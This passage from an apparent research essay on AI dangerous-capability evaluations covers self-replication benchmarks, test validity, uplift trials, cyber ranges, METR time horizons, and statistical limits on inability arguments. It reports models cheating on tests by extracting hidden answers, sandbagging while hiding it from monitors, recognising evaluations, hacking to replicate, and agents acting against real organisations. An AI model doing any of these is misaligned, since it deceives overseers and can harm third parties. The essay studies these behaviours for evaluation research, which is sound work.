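Research on replication has already moved from models that buy computing power to models that break into computers. RepliBench has tasks about buying, but a model that breaks in needs neither an account nor money. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate in Palisade Research's tests of replication by hacking rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The target machines had weak defences, and the researchers call their extrapolation to the real world an upper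 limit. A developer who had relied on identity checks to rule out replication would need a new argument.

Passing every step separately doesn't establish the outcome, because the model may be unable to combine the steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that RepliBench evaluators score the sub-tasks one by one and never run them as a single process. Because the evaluator sets up the starting state of each task, the model begins the third stage with everything in order, even if it would have made errors in the second. In a continuous run, those errors would carry over. The model would also have to stay undetected throughout, and something it did to earn money in the first stage might expose it in the last.

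Current evidence suggests that models have difficulty combining steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that lose track of their progress on longer tasks and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles. In biology, AISI found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a design task but struggled to put them together in the correct order.

Running the steps together doesn't automatically make a test more demanding. Uuk and colleagues compared two 2025 studies of whether models can replicate themselves. Black and colleagues used many separate tasks, and their results suggested that models fell short. Pan and colleagues used a few integrated scenarios and found weak evidence that models could do it, perhaps because the scenarios left out obstacles that the separate tasks included. Neither study had a model acquire resources, avoid detection and keep replicating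 without help, and Uuk and colleagues call the gap between component tasks and realistic replication "substantial".

### Does the test measure the ability?

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. Nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so anyone who writes a test for either has to argue that the scores reflect it. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to argue for a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability or trait it is named after. A researcher works out what else should be true if the test is good, then checks those predictions. Samuel Messick later described two main ways a test can fail. It can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or its scores can depend on something else.

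Evaluators of replication also have to rely on indirect support, since AISI found only limited evidence of the ability outside controlled environments. If RepliBench measures an ability to replicate, models that score higher on its separate tasks should also do better at carrying out the whole process, and RepliBench scores should predict this better than a general coding test does. Researchers have now built end-to-end tests, so they could check both predictions with fairly little effort, at least in the laboratory.

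*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, has the first of Messick's problems, as the paper acknowledges. Its tasks don't require a model to acquire computing power or money, because financial transactions are hard to simulate. The tasks also allow only one generation of copies. The paper describes acquiring computing power as central at the higher levels of ability, so even a perfect score would leave a large part of the threat model untested.

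An incomplete test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the evaluators leave out. If they omit a hard step, a model that passes will look more dangerous than it is, which is a tolerable mistake for a safety test, and a failure is still informative. If they omit an alternative route that models find easy, a model that fails will look safer than it is. Evaluators who know their test is incomplete should say which mistake is more likely, not just that the test has limitations.

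METR warns that a model may have memorised a solution, which raises its score, and that bugs in a task or in the agent software can also distort results. Under the protocol, someone reads the transcript of every run that fell short of full marks to find out why, and evaluators check that success rates fall as tasks get harder.

Evaluators can read failed runs to find cases where a capable model did badly for a trivial reason, which was the natural concern when scores were low. With scores above 60%, they need to read successful runs just as closely, in case a model found a shortcut that exists only in the test. A pass mark based on experiments with people can also misrepresent ability. Goemans and colleagues note that volunteers may not have a real attacker's motivation, in which case their scores partly reflect how hard they tried.

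### The hardest tests anyone could run

Another approach is to start with the most demanding feasible test and work back to cheaper ones. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest evaluations of an ability that someone could in principle run and use within a year or so. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) In his example for biological and chemical weapons, the model would guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. For cyberattacks, professionals would use the model to attempt difficult attacks on organisations that had agreed to take part, and would then disclose how they got in.

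A limit eval is mainly useful as a target for tests that are cheaper to run. Suppose that any model with the dangerous ability would pass the limit eval, and that any model able to pass the limit eval would pass some cheaper test. Then a model that fails the cheaper test lacks the dangerous ability. The team designing the cheaper test only has to show that it is a prerequisite for the limit eval, which is much more definite than a prerequisite for a catastrophe. But the first assumption fails if the limit eval misses a route to the outcome, so a limit eval needs a complete list of routes as much as any other test does.

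Karnofsky accepts that a model could pass a limit eval and still lack the dangerous ability, because success in a controlled setting doesn't guarantee success in the real world. But once a model passes, developers would have no practical way to find out whether it has the ability, so he would have them assume a strong possibility that it does and act accordingly. This seems right, and it gives a company that doesn't want to pay for safeguards a reason to develop better tests before its models pass the limit eval.

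Loss of control is the hardest case for this scheme. Karnofsky outlines evaluations for six dangerous abilities, but he lists evasion of oversight only as a further possibility and gives it no limit eval. He suggests existing tests of long research and engineering projects could partly cover it.

A test closer to the outcome could give a model a small budget, one server, and a month to set up copies of itself and keep at least one running while a professional security team tried to find and remove them all. It would include the live defenders and long time span that the file-copying task lacked.

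A contest with a security team would also be slow and expensive. METR designed its protocol so that a small team could complete a whole set of tasks in around a month for a few million dollars. The contest would take a month for each attempt, and evaluators would need many attempts, since METR finds that results can vary a lot between runs of the same agent on the same task. Running the attempts in parallel would require several security teams. A developer might well have trained a stronger model before the results were in.

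The danger of running such tests may be a bigger obstacle than their cost. In July 2026 AISI ran a single cyber challenge 122 times with several models, under deliberately permissive conditions that included access to the open internet. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, reassessed how it designs its tests, and was ready to resume most of the work.

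AISI had opened up internet access to give the agents the tools a real attacker would have, and this realism also made the test dangerous. Evaluators could instead run the replication contest on a closed network. But then the model would deal with simulated companies and people, and whoever built the simulation would decide how easy they were to fool.

In biology, researchers can sometimes get around this problem by substituting a harmless microbe that poses the same technical challenge as a dangerous one. It is hard to think of an equivalent for evading control, because a harmless version would have to leave out the real chance of escape.

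## How well does success on tasks predict success in the world?

Evaluators can't safely check test scores against a real escape, but researchers in software, biology and cybersecurity can observe something closer to the real outcome. These fields therefore offer the best evidence on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test's conditions. If scores reliably predicted real outcomes in those fields, evaluators would have some reason to trust them when testing for the threshold "could evade human control".

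An ideal study would score a piece of a model's work with a test and then see how the same work fared in practice. Such studies are rare, though METR has run one on small changes to software. Most other research measures only the practical result, so readers have to compare it with test scores from elsewhere.

### The same code, judged twice

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used programming test with 500 tasks, each based on a real problem in an open-source project. An automatic grader runs the model's code to check whether it fixes the problem. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). They decided whether they would accept each change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

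Maintainers don't always accept good code. To allow for this, METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores, compared with 35 points before it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic grader.

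Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. An attacker wouldn't care whether an exploit was tidy, so the gap for a cyber threshold might be smaller than 24 points. More of the gap would count for a threshold about automating AI research, because other people have to build on the code.

If the gap between automatic scores and acceptance rates were stable over time, evaluators could subtract it from future scores. METR estimated that automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, which would mean that the gap is growing, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. It is therefore unclear whether a fixed correction would work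 even for this one test.

Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after feedback, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. So METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

### Do models make skilled programmers faster?

In early 2025, the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR that tested whether such models save experienced programmers time. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could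 use AI.

The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Outside experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%. Tasks with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), yet after the trial the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Staff estimates of how much a model speeds up their work may therefore be unreliable evidence for evaluators.

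The result is compatible with the benchmark scores because solving a problem alone is different from helping an expert solve it. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five things contributed to the slowdown: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the models were unreliable, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions. Someone working on unfamiliar code might have benefited much more. An attacker inside a stranger's network would also be working with unfamiliar systems, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence that AI wouldn't help with cyberattacks.

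METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the ten developers returning from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that the 47 new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both were consistent with no effect.

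METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most, so the trial probably understates the benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made recruitment harder. Reluctance to work without AI is a problem for any study of uplift, the improvement in people's work when they have an AI system. As models become more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without one, and the comparison group becomes less representative.

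### More code, but few more releases

Even a large improvement on individual tasks may have little effect on the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week one year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The estimated effects of adopting all three were:

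| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits increased by 180%, while releases increased by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps.

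Their explanation is that people still have to review code and prepare releases, so extra code piles up at those stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human work, which means that one can hardly replace the other. To see what this implies, let X be the amount of AI-written code and H the amount of human work at the next stage. If both have equal weight, the output of that stage is

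Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Suppose code (X), human work (H) and output (Y) all start at 1. Tripling the code raises output to 1.24, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26, because human work limits output. The equal weights are an illustration, but any such formula with an elasticity this low limits how much additional code can raise output.

For thresholds about speeding up AI research, this is a strong reason not to treat the share of code written by AI as a measure of progress. The GitHub data is less reassuring about loss of control, because the bottleneck there is human review, and a model evading its overseers would not wait for anyone to review its code. It would still face other bottlenecks, such as finding computers to run on, but we can't tell from the GitHub data how much these would slow it down.

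The developers who used AI in the study had chosen to adopt it, and they might have become more active anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to address this by matching developers on past activity and checking that the two groups had followed similar trends. They had only indirect evidence of software quality, and none on software that companies make for internal use. They also could not tell whether people ignored the new apps because the apps were poor or because users hadn't found them yet.

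### Novices in a laboratory

Models have outperformed experts on written tests about biology laboratory work, which raises the concern that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

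The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The trial did find some signs of a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

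Few people in either group finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that the models gave no help.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be designed to detect. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is well below that. But the trial does not settle whether even these models would cross a threshold set at a doubling of a novice's chances.

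Hong and colleagues did not test the models themselves, so their trial doesn't directly link a test score to a laboratory result. The nearest comparison is with trials in which people write plans instead of doing the work. Vaccaro and colleagues list an Anthropic trial in which people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4. That model was also available in the laboratory trial, where the pooled estimate was 1.4. The two trials measured different things, but the comparison suggests that help with a plan may not carry over fully to laboratory work.

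There are two likely reasons for the gap between written tests and laboratory results. One is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and the models in the trial often gave incorrect DNA sequences. If this is the reason, the tests overstate the danger from novices. The other is that the participants may have used the models poorly. Participants had only four hours of training, and about 40% never uploaded an image to a model. In that case, the trial understates what a more practised novice could do. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped.

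These results concern models from mid-2025. Later models may be more useful, and future novices may be better at using them. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so success in the trial would not have shown that someone could do the whole project alone.

### A network with no defenders

AISI tests cyber ability on a cyber range, a simulated company network where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Because the steps form one continuous attack, the range avoids a weakness of RepliBench, whose evaluators score each task separately.

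But the range is an easier target than a well-defended network. It has no staff looking for intruders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

Even a small chance of detection at each step could greatly reduce an attacker's success rate. Suppose defenders have a 2% chance of noticing the attacker at each step and end the attack when they do. The chance of completing 32 steps unnoticed is 0.98^32, or about 52%, which would reduce a 30% success rate to about 16%. If the chance of being noticed is 5% per step, the success rate falls to about 6%. Tests on the range can't show which figure is closer to reality, because nobody monitors the range for attackers.

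A model might also act more quietly if it had a reason to avoid detection. It has no such reason on the test range, so its behaviour there may make it look easier to catch than it would be in the real world. The incidents of 2026, in which agents got into real organisations' systems, show that some of this ability carries over, but we can't calculate a success rate from a few incidents. The lack of defenders on the range is a particularly serious gap when testing whether a model "could evade human control".

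### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon offers a more general way to relate test results to real work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and had models attempt each one about eight times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

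p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The values of h and β come from fitting the curve. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This replaces the seven-level score in METR's earlier protocol.

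People readily extrapolate the horizon because its unit is familiar and its growth has been regular. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizons of newly released models doubled about every seven months, and the best model at the end of that period had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If that trend continues, horizons will reach one working month, or 167 hours, around 2029, or as early as 2027 at the faster rate of 2024–2025. But a one-month horizon would not by itself show that a model could spend a month evading its overseers.

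One problem with that conclusion is that a 50% horizon doesn't mean the model can reliably do tasks of that length. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, the formula implies the following for a model with a 10-hour horizon:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 3 minutes |
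| 80% | 2 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 10% | About 128 hours |

The first and last rows depend heavily on the shape of the curve, and Kwa and colleagues say they cannot confidently measure horizons at very high success rates. But the table shows why one number isn't enough for a threshold. The 99% row is the relevant one if a single error would expose a model to its overseers, but even a 10% success rate might be dangerous if the model could make many attempts without being noticed.

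Horizons also depend on whose time evaluators measure. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. The same task could therefore count as a one-hour task or as one of more than ten hours. For evading control, it isn't obvious whose time evaluators should measure.

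Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the trend held on more realistic tasks. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings changed while the model worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is decent evidence that progress isn't confined to tidy tasks. But the tasks still had automatic scoring, and few involved other people or agents, let alone opponents.

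### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

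| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same model and the same runs. At one doubling every seven months, that difference equals more than two and a half years of progress.

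The estimates vary so widely because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, so a few results strongly influenced where the curve crossed 50%.

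More long tasks would narrow the estimates, but evaluators would still have to decide how to count cheating, and the right choice depends on the threshold. An attempt that breaks the rules is a failure if the threshold concerns a model's ability to do useful research under instructions. But if evaluators want to know whether a model could evade control, its ability to find a forbidden shortcut is part of what they need to measure. Even so, counting every shortcut as a success would be misleading, because a bug in METR's test environment may have no equivalent in a company's security system.

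METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment may well be right, but the time horizon did little to support it.

### When tests underestimate a model

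Most of the evidence so far suggests that test scores exaggerate what a model can do in practice, but scores can also be too low. In METR's review of code changes, for one of 27 problems, maintainers would have accepted a change that the automatic grader had rejected. That error rate is small, but so is the sample. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, such errors can happen because the tests that come with a code change may check for one particular solution and reject another that works.

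A limited budget is probably a more serious cause. On AISI's cyber range, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process and produce) improved results by up to 59%. An attacker with more money could pay for more tokens than the evaluators did. A deployed model may also have better tools, or a person who helps when it gets stuck. Evaluators can account for some of this through elicitation, but they can't try every tool that someone might build later.

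Tests of a single agent can also understate what many copies could do. If one copy has a 2% chance of completing a plan and 100 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The true figure would be lower if the copies shared the same weaknesses, or if defenders noticed the first few attempts and stopped the rest. Even so, a 2% success rate in a test is much less reassuring if many copies could run.

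It would therefore be unsafe to lower every test result by the same amount to account for real-world conditions. Evidence from METR's maintainers might justify a lower estimate for ordinary programming, while larger budgets and more copies might justify a higher one for cyberattacks. For evading control, tests could greatly overestimate success for some reasons and greatly underestimate it for others, and nobody has the field results to tell which error is larger.

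### Can similar tasks predict untested ones?

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar tasks are, learning how well results on one predict results on another, and using that to estimate results on tasks that are too dangerous to run. Their main measure is the uplift ratio U, people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it.

In their example, experts describe each task with 18 numbers. These cover the thinking it requires, the fields of knowledge involved, the resources needed, and features of the risk such as how detectable or reversible it is. A formula compares two tasks and gives a similarity score S. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and find out how often a safe proxy task predicts its target at a given level of similarity. They would model this as

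P(valid | S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S)).

A proxy task is "valid" here if uplift on it has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the target task. In the worked example, the proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. Their similarity is 0.78, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

That 88% comes from values that Vaccaro and colleagues chose for illustration, β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59. They say that researchers would have to estimate the real values from data. With the chosen values, even a pair with zero similarity would have a 68% chance of being valid. The similarity formula also needs work, because doubling all the weights in the printed version halves the score.

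The standard for validity is also low. A correlation of 0.25 means that proxy results explain only about 6% of the variation in target results. Elsewhere in the paper, Vaccaro and colleagues ask for predictions that explain more than 25% of the variation in new data, which is much stricter but still leaves up to three-quarters unexplained. That might be enough to decide which tasks to study next, but it would be weak support for a claim that a model cannot cause a catastrophe.

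Even with better formulas and stricter standards, the method would have trouble predicting uplift on dangerous tasks from results on safe ones. Researchers can measure uplift on both tasks in a pair only if both are safe enough to run, so they would have to assume that the relationship they found also holds for a dangerous target. In the worked example, the two tasks are close on most of the 18 numbers but differ sharply on the four that describe risk. This is hard to avoid, because those differences are what make a proxy safe. Pairs of safe tasks would provide little evidence about how much such differences matter.

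Data are also scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine sets of results from public studies of AI help with harmful tasks, and only one set came with published data. Several of the studies had ten or fewer participants in each group. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, which would save time but would need many more results than these nine sets.

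To apply the method to evading control, researchers would need to replace the uplift ratio with a measure of what a model can do by itself, and add the defenders' response to the description of each task. They would also need field results, which they can't safely collect for actual evasion. It would be better to try the method first on software, where both test results and field results are available. Researchers could check whether similarity scores predict the 24-point gap between automatic grading and maintainers' decisions. If the scores didn't predict it, there would be little reason to trust them for a task that nobody can run.

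## Can any set of tests show that a model could not cause the outcome?

AI developers have mostly justified releasing their models by arguing that the models lack the ability to do serious harm. This inability argument is attractive because it makes many other questions unnecessary. If a model couldn't evade human control under any circumstances, nobody would need to ask whether it might try or how closely its overseers were watching. Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood reason to expect that a system won't cause a given harm. A developer could instead argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model could cause it but reliably won't.

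An inability argument needs an upper bound on what a model can do. Tests may fail to provide one because a score can understate the model's ability. Even an accurate score covers only a limited number of attempts, under conditions the evaluators chose.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (MIRI, 2024) argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but never upper bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and training that the evaluators gave it. They say there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have seen a model's best performance, and they think more thorough testing won't solve this as long as evaluators infer ability from behaviour.

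Their clearest example comes from a 2024 cybersecurity test. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows it was given. These are common flaws in which a program writes data past the end of its allotted memory. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Anyone who had treated 5% as roughly the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 14.

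Passing a test is weaker evidence of an ability than Barnett and Thiergart suggest. They write that a success "conclusively establishes" the ability, but the model may have cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. Evaluators can usually catch cheating by reading the transcript. They have no similar way to check whether a model that failed would have succeeded with a better prompt, because they have no transcript of that attempt.

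It would also be too strong to say that failures tell us nothing about the upper limit. Let e be the chance that the evaluators would have found an ability if the model had it. Suppose they start out thinking there is an even chance that it does, and then find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability falls to

(1 − e) / (2 − e).

This is about 17% if e is 80%, and about 1% if e is 99%. Barnett and Thiergart's statement that a failure "does not on its own provide strong evidence" of inability is consistent with this. The disagreement is therefore largely about how high e is and whether anyone can measure it.

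### How often would evaluators find a hidden ability?

Researchers can estimate e by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether evaluators can recover it. They have trained "password-locked" models, which imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning, or further training, on a few good examples often restored the ability. In 2025 Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting was enough to restore performance on multiple-choice questions, but that one of their models wrote good code again only after fine-tuning.

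These results suggest that e can be fairly high when evaluators know which ability they are looking for and have examples to train on. They are much weaker evidence about an ability that no human has. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can fine-tune a model on examples of an attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues add that a state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of software flaws.

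A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Li and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Mahran describes, told models to do badly on tests while a second model monitored their reasoning. When the models succeeded in doing badly, the monitor missed 2–6% of cases if they didn't know about the monitoring and 16–36% if they did. The researchers had asked for this behaviour, so the experiment shows that models can hide an ability to some extent, but not that they tend to.

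A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. Tice and colleagues (2025) told the model Mistral Large to do its best, but let it find a developer's note that gave it an incentive to underperform. It did worse, then returned to full performance when the researchers deleted a phrase saying that its answers were monitored. This is one model in one setting, as Mahran cautions, but a few words about the situation were enough to change the score.

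Tice and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Adding random noise to a model's weights normally makes it worse, but in models told to underperform, the noise sometimes disrupted the underperformance first, so their scores rose. This happened in all 17 combinations of model and test they tried. They warn that the effect may be weaker on harder tests, which matter most for a danger threshold.

### How much could perfectly accurate tests rule out?

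Now suppose that every score is exact because the model always tries its hardest, the evaluators have found the best prompts and tools, and the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose also that the model attempts a dangerous task 300 times, independently and under the same conditions, and fails every time.

If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

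(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model fails every attempt at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about three divided by the number of attempts. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 300 attempts, the limit is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 straight failures would happen less than one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the evaluators believed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

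A 1% chance may sound small, but a popular model gets a great many attempts:

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Successes this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | About 1 |

More generally, suppose a model will have N chances to cause the outcome, and the developer wants a 95% upper limit of m on the expected number of successes. The number of clean trials it needs is

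n ≈ 3N/m.

To bring the limit down to one expected success, evaluators therefore have to run about three times as many trials as the model will have chances to succeed in use. If the outcome is serious enough, even one expected success would be far too many.

Whether this is practical depends on how long a trial takes. Three million one-hour trials would take about 340 years if run one after another, or about four months with 1,000 running at once. A rich company could afford that for short hacking tasks. But running the month-long replication contest described earlier 300 times would take 25 years of a security team's time, and running it three million times would take 250,000 years.

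Evaluators usually reach large numbers of attempts by pooling different tasks, which makes the limit less informative. If the 300 attempts are 10 attempts at each of 30 tasks, the 1% limit applies to the average across tasks. A model that succeeds 26% of the time on one task and never on the others averages under 1%, and it would fail all 300 attempts about one time in 20. For an attacker who needs only that one task, the relevant success rate is 26%.

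Repeating the same prompt causes a similar problem. If evaluators use 10 prompts 30 times each, and success depends entirely on the prompt, they have effectively run 10 trials. The upper limit is again 26%, even though they could truthfully report 300 failures.

### When real use differs from the tests

The rule of three applies to future uses only if they resemble the trials. Let u be the upper limit from the tests, and suppose that a share q of real uses happens in situations that the tests never sampled. In the worst case the model always succeeds in those situations, so the limit on its overall success rate is

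(1 − q)u + q.

If q is 1%, increasing the number of trials from 300 to three million lowers this limit only from about 2% to about 1%. More trials under the same conditions cannot lower it further. Evaluators could sample more varied situations, but they would still need to estimate how much they had missed. For a general-purpose model, whose users keep finding new ways to use it, any estimate of q is largely guesswork.

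An adversary makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. Suppose only one of a million possible prompts makes a model carry out a successful attack. A tester who picks a prompt at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, while an attacker who already knows it succeeds every time. Three million random trials would probably include that prompt, but if prompts can be slightly longer, there could be far more than a million to test.

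The word "could" in a threshold refers to this worst case, which in the earlier notation is the maximum of P(a, w) over all the situations w that count. Random trials estimate an average, so to learn about the maximum, evaluators have to search for the worst situation. If they don't find a dangerous one, that is reassuring only if attackers would be worse at searching.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that, in principle, evaluators could meet this standard for human misuse. Evaluators can study a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it for dangerous tasks, while an attacker may have access only to the finished product. Evaluators lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators can outdo a well-resourced state and think it extremely likely that current tests miss important threats.

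For loss of control, the adversary could be the model itself. A model that was trying to evade its overseers might fail every test and act only when it had a good chance of success. Its real attempts would then differ systematically from the trials, so repeating the trials would add little evidence. Evaluators can set up "honeypots", situations where a model appears able to do harm unnoticed. Misbehaviour in a honeypot reveals a problem, but as Barnett and Thiergart note, good behaviour isn't strong evidence of safety, because the model may have recognised the test.

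### The same problem in aircraft software

Software engineers ran into these limits of testing long before AI companies did. In the early 1990s, civil aviation had a widely quoted requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The requirement formally excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements that applied to everything else. They asked how much testing it would take to justify a claim that software met such a requirement.

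They assumed that failures arrive at a constant average rate, and that the observer has no prior information about that rate. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for the next 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, engineers would first have to see a billion failure-free hours, or more than 114,000 years.

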